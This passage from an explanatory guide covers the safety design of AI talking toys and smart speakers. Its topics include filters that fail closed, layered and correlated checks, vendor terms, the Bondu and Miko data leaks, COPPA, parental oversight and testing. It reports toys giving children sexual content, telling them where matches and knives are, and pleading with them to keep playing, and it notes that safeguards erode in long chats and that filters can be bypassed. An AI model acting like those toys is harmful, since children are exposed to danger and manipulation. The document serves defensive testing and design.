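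A toy could instead use a parent's phone as its computer and connect to it by Bluetooth. The toy would stay cheap and the recordings would stay in the house, but it would stop talking whenever the parent took the phone to work.

### When the connection drops

Connections fail often enough that a builder has to plan for failures. Murray and colleagues bought a fourth toy, Robot MINI, but couldn't fully test it because it couldn't stay online long enough to work.

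If the toy loses its connection between replies, it can play stored lines or a stored game. If the connection fails during a reply, the toy should play only complete sentences, because "You can touch the stove if it's cold" becomes dangerous advice without its last three words. This is another reason to send and approve whole sentences.

The harder case is when the toy can still reach the language model but the filter returns no result, perhaps because it crashed or took too long. The toy can then fail closed and not speak the reply, or fail open and speak it unchecked.

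Failing open may look harmless, because filters are rarely down. But a failure on a server affects every toy at once. Suppose a company has sold 50,000 toys, the filter fails for one afternoon, and each toy composes 50 replies in that time, of which one in 200 is unsafe. If the toys fail open, children will hear 12,500 unsafe replies:

50,000 × 50 / 200 = 12,500

A working filter that misses 5% would have let through 625. Failures may also be more common on unusual inputs, such as a very long reply or an empty transcript, and these most need checking.

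When the filter is down, the toy should therefore block anything a model has just composed for a child. It can play a recording instead, such as "My ears aren't working properly. If it's important, please tell a grown-up." The second sentence matters because the filter on the child's words is down too, so nobody will get an alert if the child says someone is hurting her.

When the filter is unavailable, an adult's smart speaker should block responses about medicines and self-harm. It can still set timers and read out approved reminders, because those don't need a filter, and it should still be able to call for help. A company could let adults choose in advance whether ordinary conversation continues without the filter.

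Mozilla.ai's program for running Qwen3Guard-Stream fails closed, meaning that it marks text as invalid when the filter returns no usable verdict. But the filter's code doesn't work with version 5 of a library it depends on, and an automatic update could install that version. The filter would then not start, and if the toy's main program carried on without it, the toy would fail open.

The program also needs a deadline for the filter's verdict. For the first sentence, the toy might wait one second, play "Hmm, let me think", wait two more seconds and then play a stored line. The program should ignore any later verdict.

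### Combining a local check with a server filter

The microcontroller can't run a guard model, but it controls the loudspeaker. A builder can use this to make silence the default:

1. The server checks each sentence. If the sentence passes, the server attaches a digital signature that covers the audio, its text and its position in the conversation.
2. The toy keeps its amplifier switched off.
3. When a sentence arrives, the toy verifies the signature and compares the text with a short list of forbidden words.
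4. If both checks pass, the toy switches on the amplifier and plays the sentence.
5. If the signature is missing, wrong or late, or the list finds a match, the toy plays a stored recording.

With this design, if the server has a fault, the device plays a stored recording instead of unchecked speech. The stop button should switch off the amplifier directly, so it works even if the program has frozen.

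The word list can catch some replies that a server filter might approve. The toy rabbit that told a BBC reporter "I can't help with killing you" was giving a crisis message, which a general-purpose filter could well classify as safe. A local list that included "killing" would have stopped it. The list should be short and specific, because if it blocked every word beginning with "kill", the toy could never say "killer whale".

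| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, on the toy | Speech that nobody checked, stray audio from a cancelled reply | Anything the server wrongly approved |
| Word list, on the toy | Words the toy should never say | "In the kitchen drawer" |
| Small classifier, on a smart speaker | Clearly sexual or violent sentences in any wording | Dangers that depend on the question or the child's age |
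| Guard model, on the server | Unsafe answers in context | Subjects its rules and training leave out |
| Later review of the log | Problems that build up over days | Nothing in time for the child who heard it |

A smart speaker could also use a cascade, in which a small classifier handles the clear cases and passes only the doubtful ones to a larger model. *COGNIT-Guard* uses a cascade of this kind across a computer's main processor and its AI accelerator. If a local check takes 20 ms and passes 15% of sentences to a server check that takes 300 ms, the average is 65 ms:

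20 + 0.15 × 300 = 65 ms

A cascade lets the small local classifier approve sentences by itself, so nothing corrects a mistake it makes with high confidence. In a children's toy, that classifier should be able to block a sentence by itself but never to approve one without the server. The server checks every sentence anyway, so this adds little delay.

### Why similar filters fail together

Two filters are much better than one only if they miss different unsafe replies. Suppose a server filter misses 10% of unsafe replies and a local classifier misses 40%. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% of unsafe replies would get past both.

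Now suppose that 8% of unsafe replies belong to a kind that neither filter learned to recognise, such as telling a child where the matches are. Let *s* be this share, and let *m1* and *m2* be the two miss rates on all the other unsafe replies. Then:

combined misses = s + (1 − s) × m1 × m2

With *s* = 0.08, *m1* = 0.02 and *m2* = 0.35, the filters still miss about 10% and 40% when tested separately, but together they miss 8.6%, more than twice the earlier rate. The second filter barely helps, and testing the filters separately would not have revealed this.

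Filters often miss the same unsafe replies because developers use one model to train another. StreamGuard, for example, learned from Qwen3Guard's scores. If Qwen3Guard wrongly scored a dangerous continuation as safe, StreamGuard learned to rate the opening as less risky. For complete replies, StreamGuard learned from the labels in its training data instead, which limits the effect of these errors. Kavumba and colleagues don't report how often both filters missed the same reply. Multiplying the miss rates of the largest versions, 4.9% and 7.9%, gives 0.4%, but this is almost certainly too low because it assumes the two filters' misses are independent.

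Combining a small filter on the device with a large one on the server is the most convenient option, but it may be the worst in this respect. The small model in *MobileGrail* first learned by imitating the verdicts of Gemini 3.8 Flash. In tests, it stopped 71–76% of violations, compared with 95.5% for Gemini. If a device used both, the small filter would mainly be a weaker copy of the server filter, although Zhang and colleagues also trained the small model on harms that their software had verified independently.

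A builder will usually gain more from checks that work in different ways than from similar ones. A word list, a limit on topics and a guard model with rules written for young children are unlikely to miss all the same unsafe replies. The builder can test this by running every filter on the same set of unsafe replies and counting the ones that all of them miss.

### Who is responsible when a toy maker rents a model

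Most toy makers rent a language model from an AI company and pay for each use. The AI company trains the model. The toy maker writes the standing instructions and decides what filters to add. A parent who reads the name of a famous AI company on the box may assume that this company checks what the toy says to children. The companies' terms mostly give that job to the toy maker:

| Company | Products for children | Who has to filter | What the AI company does |
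|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini API) | Not allowed for under-18s | The developer chooses suitable safety settings | Supplies safety features, keeps logs for a limited time to detect violations |
| OpenAI | Allowed if the developer keeps minors safe and obeys privacy law | The developer, with some tools from OpenAI | Monitors use for violations |
| Anthropic | Allowed with extra safeguards | The developer | Monitors use, audits developers, can suspend accounts |

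Google's terms are the strictest. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid developers to use the API in any service that is "directed towards or is likely to be accessed by" people under 18. Google itself offers Gemini to children through its smart speakers, but another company couldn't use this API to build a talking bear. These terms don't cover direct use of Google Cloud, so a toy maker using that would have to check a separate contract. Murray and colleagues mention a Google case study that seems to imply that Gemini helps provide the guardrails in Miko's products.

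Some of the same terms matter for an adult's smart speaker. Developers may not use the API to give medical advice, which is another reason to have prepared replies about medicine tablets. If an answer draws on Google Search, the developer may not modify it without written permission and must display it with search suggestions, which a device without a screen can't do. A filter that cut a sentence from such an answer would seem to break the rule against modifying it, so it should block the whole answer.

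OpenAI's position is less clear. It told Murray and colleagues that nobody under 13 may use its models, yet it lets other companies put those models in toys for small children. Its usage policies require those companies to "keep minors safe", and its policies for protecting teenagers argue that developers are "best positioned to understand the risks" of their own products. That is reasonable, since only the toy maker knows the child's age and which cards the child owns, but a small toy company may have nobody who knows how to test a filter.

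Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the most detailed list of duties. It asks organisations that serve minors to use filtering and monitoring, provide ways to report problems, and comply with child-privacy laws such as COPPA in the US. They must also tell users that they are talking to an AI, which a screenless toy would need to do aloud. Anthropic may supply standing instructions designed for child safety, but warns that such measures are "not infallible".

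The terms are only useful if someone enforces them. PIRG tested how easily a developer can sign up, and Futurism reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG then built an imitation AI teddy bear on Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's platforms, each in less than 15 minutes. A toy that runs on a well-known model may therefore not have been checked by the company that made the model.

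An AI company may not know that a toy is using its model. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that OpenAI had no direct relationship with the toy maker Alilo and had seen no traffic from Alilo's domain. OpenAI was investigating whether Alilo was reaching its models by another route. If a toy maker rents a model through a reseller, the AI company sees only the reseller's account, and its warnings may never reach the people who wrote the toy's instructions.

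Several parties can also see what a child says. The toy maker can see whatever it stores, and the AI company may keep its own logs. For paid use of the Gemini API, Google keeps prompts and replies for a limited period, only to detect violations or meet legal requirements. With the free version, human reviewers may read them, which makes it unsuitable for testing a prototype on real children's conversations. Other companies may receive data too. The National (2025) quotes a disclaimer that came with Miko's robot, under which the company "may share some data with third-party game developers and advertising partners".

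These logs don't protect the child during a conversation. An AI company that looks for violations can warn the toy maker or close its account, as OpenAI did with FoloToy, but by then children have heard the replies. The toy maker has to block unsafe speech as it happens. It should also name a person who receives alerts and can switch off open conversation in every toy.

### Tampering and changes after sale

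Anyone with physical access to a device can try to alter it. *Breaking SafetyCore* describes a successful attack on the image filter on a Google Pixel 6. An older brother might tamper with the filter in a young child's teddy bear, and so might a previous owner if the toy is second-hand. The toy should run only software signed by the company, and a full reset should restore the original settings.

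A toy's owner can't tamper with a filter on a server, but may be able to bypass it. If the toy stores the password for the toy maker's account with the AI company, someone can extract it and use the model without the filter. The toy should instead connect to the toy maker's own server, which keeps the password and runs every reply through the filter.

Sometimes the manufacturer lets owners change the model. FoloToy's bear Kumma came with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but owners could select other models on a web page. Tests with GPT-4o are weak evidence of how the bear behaves with another model. A separate filter that checks every reply, whichever model produced it, limits the harm, but the company should still test each model it offers and allow only adults to switch models.

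The toy's behavior can also change without the owner doing anything. After FoloToy put Kumma back on sale, PIRG found that it no longer explained how to light matches. The next change to a model or its instructions could just as easily make a toy less safe without changing how it looks. Many AI companies let developers choose a fixed version of a model, which stays the same until the company retires it. When that happens, the toy maker should repeat its safety tests before switching and tell parents which model the toy uses.

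Filters on the device have the opposite problem, because they can stay the same for too long. A toy that has spent six months in a cupboard still has its old word list. When a child finds it again, the toy should install the current list before it starts an open conversation, and play only stored games until then.

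## Giving caregivers oversight

Every filter lets an unsafe reply through sooner or later, quite possibly while the parent is in another room. Caregivers have four ways to guard against this or to find out about it:

| Oversight | What it can prevent | What it only reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Settings made beforehand | Subjects, hours and features the caregiver has ruled out | Nothing |
| Listening in | The next bad sentence, or a child acting on the last one | The sentence the child has just heard |
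| Alerts during use | Harm that takes time to happen | A worrying remark, or a reply the filter recognised |
| Transcripts and summaries | A repeat on another day, if the caregiver changes something | Everything that has already happened |

Only the settings go on working while the caregiver is asleep or at work.

### Settings made beforehand

A limit protects a child only if the system that runs the conversation enforces it. Miko advertised daily time limits for its Miko 3 robot as part of a $14.99-a-month subscription. Murray and colleagues bought the subscription, set a limit of 30 minutes with a break reminder every 15, and kept playing. The robot gave no reminders and didn't switch off. According to a note in the app, the control covered only the "Kids Zone", which is part of the phone app, not the robot.

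Miko later told two US senators that it had "parental tools that allow caregivers to set time limits". In their reply, Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026) quote this assurance, point to the failed test and ask whether Miko will fix the problem.

Time limits aren't technically hard to build. According to Common Sense Media, some AI toys cap free use at 30 hours a month, so their makers can already count minutes and end a conversation. The same counter could enforce a limit of 30 minutes a day. The counter belongs on the server, which handles every reply, because a limit that depends on the parent's phone may fail when the phone is off.

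Miko asks parents for the child's date of birth, and Curio asks for an age. A date of birth lets the setting change as the child grows, whereas a toy set to age five may still be set to five three years later. But identity thieves can use a full date of birth, and the month and year would be enough. Kumma had no age setting. Parents could type in a few facts about their child, but the bear did not seem to use them.

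Topics are harder to restrict than hours. Miko lets parents block up to 15 words or phrases. A parent worried about fire could use four of them on "matches", "lighter", "candle" and "stove", and blocking "matches" might also block the card game. Curio lets parents write a "custom prompt" describing what the toy should know and be like. This is more flexible, but models don't always follow such instructions. A parent could also loosen the toy's behaviour by accident, for example by writing "Always answer her questions honestly." The filter should therefore run after the parent's prompt, and the parent's settings should only be able to make it stricter.

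Topic settings are most useful where families disagree. All three of the toys that Murray and colleagues could test properly would talk about religion. When asked whether the Bible really happened, Miko 3 called it "a mix of history and imagination". Some parents would be happy with that answer and others furious, so no general filter can suit everyone. A short list of switches for subjects such as religion, death and where babies come from would let each family decide, with a prepared reply for each subject.

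### Listening in

One advantage of a talking toy over a chatbot on a phone is that everyone in the room can hear it. A parent at the kitchen sink can follow both sides of the conversation without an app and, if it turns to looking for matches, can say no before the child stands up.

Parents who are further away need a remote connection to the toy. Miko's app, for example, lets a parent or child start a video call between the robot and the parent's phone. Letting parents listen silently through the toy's microphone would also let anyone who broke into the account eavesdrop. In *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, Thacker (2026) describes getting into the console that Bondu's staff used to manage its toys. He praises the company because the console had no way to tap a microphone or change what a toy said during a conversation.

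### Alerts during use

None of the toys that Murray and colleagues tested in 2025 could alert a parent when a sensitive subject came up, and none let a parent switch the toy off remotely. Bondu and Grem, another of Curio's toys, have what their apps call safety centres, but their alerts were sometimes late in Common Sense Media's tests.

If a toy alerts parents only when its filter catches an unsafe reply, they learn only about replies the child never heard, because the filter blocks the ones it catches. To find the replies the filter missed, the company needs a different check, such as a larger model that reads the day's conversations overnight. The parent would find out too late to help that evening, but before the child next picks up the toy.

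Alerts are more useful for what the child says, but false alarms can lead parents to ignore them. Suppose a child makes 200 remarks a day, or 73,000 a year, and the system wrongly flags one in a thousand. The parents will get 73 false alerts a year. If the system also flags two remarks they need to know about, only two of the 75 alerts matter, and the parents may have muted the app before those two arrive.

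One remedy is to send immediate alerts only for self-harm, abuse and urgent danger, and put everything else in a weekly list. Each alert should quote the exchange before and after the flagged words. A parent who sees "I want to hurt myself" between two lines about cuddling a teddy bear can probably guess that the child said "hug".

Sending the alert to the right person is harder. If a child tells the toy that someone at home hurts her, the alert may go to that person. In a letter to Bondu's chief executive, US senator Hassan (2026) asks whether the company looks for signs of abuse, how it reports them to the police, and whether anyone checks that a parent who deletes a conversation isn't deleting evidence of a crime.

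Having a trained person read a flagged exchange before anyone contacts the family is better than automatically reporting it to the police, because "He hit me with his sword!" is a normal thing to say in a game of pirates. A stranger will therefore sometimes read a child's private conversation, and the company should tell parents this at the start. Families could also name a second contact, such as a grandparent.

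### What current products show

Independent testers examined the toys in this table in 2025 and early 2026, and the companies may have changed them since.

| Product | Settings | Alerts | Record for parents | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miko 3 | Birth date, interests, 15 blocked phrases, blocked apps | None | Weekly and monthly totals, no transcript | Biometric data for up to three years |
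| Curio's Grok | Age, interests, custom prompt | None | Full transcript, as the conversation happens | 90 days, or until a parent deletes it |
| Bondu | Goals for the child | Some, often late | Transcript and highlights | Unclear |
| FoloToy's Kumma | Facts about the child, opening line | None | None | No stated policy |

FoloToy claimed that its website let parents "monitor your child's experience", but Murray and colleagues found no sign of this. In February 2026, Blackburn and Blumenthal asked FoloToy whether it keeps transcripts and which parental controls it switches on by default.

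Neither group of testers reported whether blocked replies appear in the parents' record. Blocked replies should be included, because a parent who sees that the toy generated a reply about where the matches are has a reason to move them. But the record has to make clear what the child heard. A label on each reply would do this, such as "played", "blocked before playing" or "stopped after 'You could look in'".

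Amazon's and Google's speakers rely heavily on settings chosen in advance, such as Kids Mode and Google's three levels of filtering. A caregiver can run a short test to find out what else is offered by a speaker or by a companion for older people, such as the tabletop robot ElliQ. The caregiver asks one question that the device will answer and one that it will refuse, interrupts a third reply halfway, then opens the app to see what appears there and how long it takes. Checking the app again after the stated deletion date shows whether it has removed the conversation, but not whether the company has deleted its own copy.

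### How much a parent would have to read

A full transcript is the most complete record, but it is long. Suppose a child plays with the toy for an hour a day, and one of them is talking for 40 minutes of that. At 150 words a minute, this produces:

40 × 150 = 6,000 words a day

An adult who reads 240 words a minute would need 25 minutes to read a 6,000-word daily transcript, or almost three hours a week. Few parents will do this for long, especially as most of the conversation will be harmless.

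Reading a sample is more realistic but misses a lot. A parent who spends five minutes a day reads a fifth of the transcript, and so has a 20% chance of seeing any particular bad exchange. If the toy makes the same kind of mistake once a day for five days, the chance of seeing it at least once rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Sampling can reveal a habit, such as begging the child to stay, but will usually miss a single dangerous answer.

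### Errors and gaps in the transcript

Transcripts are much less reliable for the child's speech than for the toy's. Li measured a 15% word error rate for five- to seven-year-olds, using a recogniser adapted to children. If the child speaks 2,000 of the 6,000 words in a day, that rate would mean about 300 errors. The 37% rate for three- and four-year-olds would mean about 750. Murray and colleagues found Curio's transcripts reasonably accurate, but the speakers in their tests were researchers, not small children.

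In a chained pipeline, the toy's half of the transcript is the text that the synthesiser read out, but the child's half comes from a speech recogniser, which can make mistakes. The app could print the child's words in grey wherever the recogniser's confidence was low, so that a parent would know not to confront a child over a single grey word.

Missing words can mislead a parent more than wrong ones. Common Sense Media found gaps in parents' transcripts, possibly because the apps remove rude words or names. A company that removes words should leave a visible mark in their place, because the missing word may be the reason the parent is reading.

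### Summaries

A summary saves parents time, but they have to trust whoever or whatever wrote it. Miko's weekly report showed 19 minutes of use in a week when Murray and colleagues had used the robot for more than an hour. It also sorted the time into categories that sound like areas of child development, such as "Socio Emotional", which included a music app, a TV app and animated Barbie videos.

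The highlights in Bondu's and Grem's apps didn't reflect the range of subjects that Common Sense Media's testers had discussed with the toys. Common Sense Media also doubts that such features can reveal much about a child. A child who asks many questions about dinosaurs may love dinosaurs, or may only have found that the toy answers those questions well.

If a language model writes the summary, it will tend to describe what took up most of the time. A 20-second exchange about matches makes up about 0.6% of an hour, so it would get roughly half a word in a 100-word summary that divided its space by time. The parents would read, accurately, that their daughter enjoyed a card game and learned about ducks, but the summary would omit the exchange about matches.

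The app should therefore quote possible problems word for word before giving the general summary. A company can test the summaries by inserting one dangerous exchange into each of 100 ordinary transcripts and counting how many summaries mention it. The model that writes the summaries shouldn't be the one that talks to the child, because a model that failed to detect a problem in its own reply may well miss it again when summarizing.

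### Whether parents look at all

Common Sense Media says that many parents don't use parental controls because the controls are confusing or hard to find, or don't do what parents need. It gives no figure, but a toy company could easily get one by counting how many accounts open the log in a week.

The figure matters because it limits what any record can achieve. Let *u* be the share of families who open the log, *r* the share of bad exchanges that they come across when they do, and *f* the share that the log records correctly. Then:

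bad exchanges that a parent sees = u × r × f

In an invented example with *u* = 0.4, *r* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.8, parents see about 6 of every 100 bad exchanges. If listing likely problems first on the app's front page raises *r* to 0.7, they see about 22. Parents still don't know about the other 78, so a builder can't rely on the log to make up for a weak filter.

### When the logs leak

A company that offers caregivers a log has to store it even if nobody reads it, and anything stored can leak. Bondu's logs leaked in January 2026, although the people who found the leak reported it straight away.

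A neighbour who had ordered two of the toys asked Thacker to check whether they were safe. A friend, Joel Margolis, noticed the address of a console in the technical headers of Bondu's site and found a page with a "Login with Google" button. It looked like a page for parents, but it let anyone with a Google account into the console that Bondu's staff used.

The console held every conversation children had had with the toy, along with their names and birth dates, their relatives' names, and the goals their parents had set. More than 50,000 transcripts were exposed, according to Hassan's letter, which draws on reporting by Wired. Someone with this information could approach a child and sound like a family friend. The two researchers could also have restarted toys or updated the toys' software, which might have let an attacker replace any safety check that runs on the toy. A separate flaw revealed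 a child's profile to anyone who guessed the right ID number.

Hassan's letter dates the discovery to 10 January 2026. Thacker's timeline says 10 January 2025, but this must be a slip, because Thacker says it was a weekend and that date was a Friday. Margolis emailed Bondu's support address at 4:43 pm, reached the chief executive on LinkedIn and sent a full report at 6:44 pm. Bondu took the console offline ten minutes later and fixed the flaws by the next day. It told the researchers that its access records showed no other intruders.

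Parents could hardly have foreseen this. Bondu's website had a safety page and mentioned two certifications. It also said that only authorised members of the core team could see personal data, but according to Thacker, the whole team shared customer support work, so everyone had access.

Bondu had also made some good choices, such as automatically deleting audio recordings after a set time. The lasting problem was the text. The toy used earlier conversations to give the model context, so deleting the parents' copy isn't enough if another copy remains in the toy's memory.

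A month later, Blackburn and Blumenthal reported a leak at Miko. Their staff had recorded the network traffic of a Miko 3 and found that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the robot's spoken replies since December 2025, from thousands and possibly tens of thousands of conversations. According to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, the replies often included names and details of the conversations, and the company took the data down after receiving the senators' letter.

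The Miko leak shows that storing only the toy's side of a conversation can still expose a child's private details, even though it avoids storing the child's voice. A reply such as "Happy sixth birthday, Ella! I'm sorry Grandma is in hospital" reveals the child's name, her age and a relative's illness. The families also got little in return for the risk, because Miko's app didn't show parents any transcripts.

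### Keeping less

Parents want both privacy and information. In Common Sense Media's poll, 42% wanted AI toys to save no data, which would leave parents with nothing to review. Another 27% would accept storage if they could view and delete the data, and 19% would accept it only if the data stayed on the device.

The easiest compromise is to keep transcripts for less time. If each child's transcripts grow by 6,000 words a day, a company that keeps them for 90 days holds 540,000 words per child. Keeping them for 14 days reduces that to 84,000, and a parent who checks the app once a week can still see every transcript. The company could keep flagged exchanges longer in a separate store that few employees can open.

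The company could also encrypt each transcript, send it to the parent's phone, and then delete it from the server. Someone who broke into the server would find only the latest conversations. But the company could no longer search old conversations for replies that its filter missed, unless parents chose to share them.

### What US law requires

The main US law on children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces through a rule. The latest amendments to that rule took effect on 23 June 2025. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them, so toy makers must now follow the new version.

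The eCFR's current *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* covers children under 13. It counts a recording of a child's voice as personal information, as well as a voiceprint, which software can use to recognise the speaker. Other information a child gives online also counts once the company links it to an identifier such as a name or a device's serial number, so a transcript stored under a family's account would normally qualify.

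Before collecting any of this, a company must tell a parent what it will collect and why, and get consent in a way that makes it likely the person consenting is the parent. Accepted methods include a signed form, a card payment that notifies the account holder, and a video call with trained staff. The company must also let parents agree to the collection without agreeing to share the data with third parties, unless the product can't work without that sharing. A toy company that uses another company's language model could argue that the toy can't work without sending the child's words to the model's maker, but it would find it much harder to justify sharing them with an advertising partner this way.

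Kumma began talking without asking for consent, both out of the box and after Murray and colleagues had set it up on the website. They also mention a 2025 case in which the FTC accused another company, Apitor, of collecting the precise location of thousands of children without proper consent.

Consent rules are looser for recordings that a company deletes at once. The FTC said in 2017 that it would not act against a company for failing to get consent if the company used a child's recording only in place of typed words and then deleted it immediately. The current rule also makes an exception for recordings that a company deletes as soon as it has responded. This exception could cover the audio in a simple voice command, but a toy that saves transcripts for parents still has to get consent for the text.

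Under the eCFR's *Data retention and deletion requirements*, a company may keep a child's information only as long as is reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for, and never indefinitely. The company must publish a written policy that states why it collects the information, the business need for keeping it, and a timeframe for deleting it. The rule doesn't set a number of days, so retention periods of 14 and 90 days could both be legal if the company can justify them. Three years for biometric data looks harder to justify, and Blackburn and Blumenthal ask Miko why it needs to keep the data that long.

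COPPA also gives parents the right to review what a company has collected from their child and to refuse further use of it. This right does less for safety than it seems to, because it covers information from the child and may not extend to the toy's replies, and because a company that has deleted a conversation has nothing to show. A builder who wants parents to see what the toy said has to provide that access voluntarily.

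### The privacy of the person overseen

The law treats a child's privacy mainly as something for parents to manage, but an older child may want some privacy from them. A ten-year-old might ask a toy about puberty or her parents' arguments because she doesn't want to ask her family. If she finds out that her mother reads everything she says to it, she may stop asking, or ask a chatbot that has no filter for children.

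The argument for letting parents read everything is that the conversation isn't private anyway, because the company stores it and its staff may be able to open it. A child who treats the toy as a secret friend has misunderstood what it is, and a parent is a better person to read about her worries than a stranger in customer support.

A reasonable compromise is to show parents less as the child gets older. For a four-year-old, the app could show the full transcript. For a ten-year-old, it could show the topics discussed and any urgent alerts, and open the full transcript only after an alert. The toy can't promise an 11-year-old complete secrecy, because COPPA lets her parents ask for what the company has collected. The toy should tell her this aloud, for example by saying, "Your grown-ups can see some of what we talk about."

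In her letter, Hassan asks what Bondu does to protect children who talk to a toy their family doesn't own, such as a friend who comes to play. The friend's parents have not agreed to anything. A guest button that stops the toy from storing the conversation would help, but only if someone remembers to press it. Hassan also asks whether children can have their own data deleted, including after they have grown up.

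Adults have a stronger claim to privacy than children, even if they need care. When a daughter buys a talking companion for her father, he should decide what she can see as long as he is able. She may only need to know that he asked about his medication four times today. A full transcript would also show her what he said about her new husband. COPPA doesn't protect him, because it applies only to children.

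Dementia makes consent harder, because a user may agree to share conversations in the morning and forget by the afternoon. The device should regularly remind the user about the sharing, for example by saying "Anna gets a message if you sound unwell." If the user objects, the device should stop sending the caregiver anything except emergency alerts until someone has talked it over with the user.

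## Testing a finished device

A toy built from good parts can still give a child an unsafe answer. The speech recogniser may mishear, the filter may time out, or the loudspeaker may play audio that the server has already rejected. Testers therefore have to talk to the finished toy and record what it says.

### What PIRG and Common Sense Media tested

Most of the public evidence about how AI toys behave comes from two American advocacy groups. In all of their tests, the people talking to the toys were adult researchers.

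| Test | Toys | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| PIRG, November 2025 | Kumma, Curio's Grok, Miko 3, Robot MINI | One toy discussed sex at length; some told researchers where to find matches or knives |
| PIRG follow-up, December 2025 | Included Alilo's bunny | The bunny gave sexually explicit answers |
| Common Sense Media, January 2026 | Grem, Bondu, Miko 3 | Testers judged 27% of outputs unsuitable for children |
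| PIRG, November 2026 | Seven, including Alilo's bunny, GoLabs' panda, Kumma, Grok, Miko 3 and Ropet's robotic pet | The bunny and the panda failed, while Kumma and Miko 3 improved |

In PIRG's 2026 test, the panda and the bunny both gave sexually explicit answers and helped researchers find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice. The panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained step by step how to light a match. The bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, suggested where to find bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags.

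Safety settings can also fail. Ropet's pet took photos of a researcher while its "Minor Mode" was on, although Ropet claims that this setting prevents new photos. A tester should therefore check both what the toy says and whether each safety setting works.

Miko 3 was less likely to protest when researchers ended a conversation than it was in earlier tests. Giella (2026) adds in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that the toy's chatbot can now be switched off entirely.

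PIRG's results show what a toy can do, but not how often it does it. One explicit answer proves that a toy can produce them, but a toy could still produce one after twenty good answers. The researchers were also looking for failures, so a child who mostly talks about everyday things would hear fewer bad replies than they did. The seven toys were not a random sample of the more than 50 on Amazon's US site, so two failures out of seven are weak evidence of the failure rate across the market.

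### What the 27% figure means

Common Sense Media's researchers tested each toy by asking it prepared questions and by playing with it freely. They set the accounts to ages between 6 and 13. The toys' unsuitable replies involved self-harm, drugs, mature subjects, poor boundaries, risky advice and unsafe role play.

The 27% figure combines all three toys, so parents can't use it to tell which one is safest. It also counts replies of very different severity together. If the testers had asked different questions, the same toys could have produced 10% or 50%.

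A percentage is less precise when it is based on fewer replies. If testers judge 27 of 100 replies unsuitable, the true rate for that kind of conversation could plausibly be from 19% to 36%. With 270 of 1,000, the range narrows to 24–30%. A test report should give the number of replies for each toy and each category.

No account was set to an age below six. Common Sense Media still recommends against AI toys for children five and under, but it bases that advice mainly on how young children develop. The group also found that all three toys had guardrails on sensitive subjects, that simple requests such as asking for a joke often succeeded, and that the toys often rejected obvious stereotypes.

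A tester should use the youngest age in a device's advertising, because the age on the box is a poor guide. Common Sense Media found toys labelled 13+ whose advertising showed children aged three to eight, and campaigners found Amazon listings that promoted toys for three-year-olds while giving an age range of 16 to 18.

### Can a company repair a toy that failed?

Two toys that failed in 2025 had very different results a year later.

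FoloToy's bear Kumma discussed sex at length. One day after PIRG published its report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy stopped selling the bear for a time. In the 2026 test, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats.

The guardrails on Alilo's bunny failed when PIRG tested it in December 2025. A spokesperson told NBC News that the company was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". The guardrails failed again when PIRG retested the bunny in 2026, and PIRG concluded that any changes Alilo had made were not enough.

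Kumma's improvement is good evidence that a company can repair a badly failing toy within a year, but it doesn't show which repair worked. FoloToy may have changed the model, the standing instructions, the filter or all of them, and testers outside the company can't tell which. Other builders would need to know that to copy the repair.

Alilo promised to investigate its bunny, but that promise isn't evidence that it fixed the toy. A company that says it has fixed a toy should publish what it changed, how many times it repeated the failed conversations and how many of those attempts still failed.

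### Why filters weaken in long conversations

The filters in the panda and the bunny became less reliable as the conversations went on. This fits OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that parts of its models' safety training can degrade in long exchanges.

One likely cause is that a language model chooses each word based on all the text it has received, including the toy maker's instructions. As the conversation grows, the instructions are still there but have less influence. Suppose they are 500 words long. After the first 100 words of conversation, they make up 83% of the text. After an hour of play, which might add 6,000 words, they make up less than 8%.

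Earlier replies also act as examples, and the model tends to continue their pattern. If the toy has already told a slightly frightening story, the next one may be more frightening. Some systems delete the oldest messages to save money. If one of those messages contained the child's age, the model may start to answer as if it were talking to an adult.

A separate filter can also weaken. Ivry and Watanabe found that a language model's ability to detect an unsafe turn can depend on where that turn comes in the conversation.

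The toy tests can't show which of these causes applied to the panda or the bunny. But Kumma's result suggests weakening is avoidable. A builder could, for example, restart the model's conversation every 20 minutes with fresh instructions and a short, checked summary of the game so far.

### Why single questions miss the problem

In many safety tests, the tester asks one question, records the answer and starts a new conversation. These tests measure only the first reply, when the instructions have the most influence.

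Suppose a toy gives an unsafe answer to 0.1% of a child's remarks during the first 50 replies and to 1% during the next 50. A test with 1,000 separate questions would find about one failure, and the toy would look fairly safe. But the chance of at least one failure in a session of 100 replies would be:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 42%

If the rate had stayed at 0.1% throughout, the chance would be only about 10%.

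That 10% also shows why a failure late in a conversation doesn't prove that the filter has weakened. A longer session gives the toy more chances to fail, even if each reply is as safe as the first. To separate the two effects, a tester can ask the question about matches as the 5th remark in one set of sessions, the 50th in another and the 100th in a third. If the toy fails much more often in the third set, the length of the conversation is probably the cause.

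Testers should also vary the conversation before the question. An hour of pirate stories could make a question about knives seem like part of the story, a risk that may be small after an hour of card games.

### A test procedure

A builder can do all of the following steps, and an outside tester can do most of them with a toy bought from a shop.

1. **Record the version.** Note the model, the instructions, the filter, the toy's software and every setting in the app. Without this, nobody can tell later which version passed.
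2. **Write the conversations.** Include ordinary play, innocent questions with dangerous answers, disclosures, attempts to get round the filter and requests to repeat what someone has said.
3. **Use realistic voices.** Cover the ages and accents of the children who will use the toy, including children who mumble, pause and change their minds.
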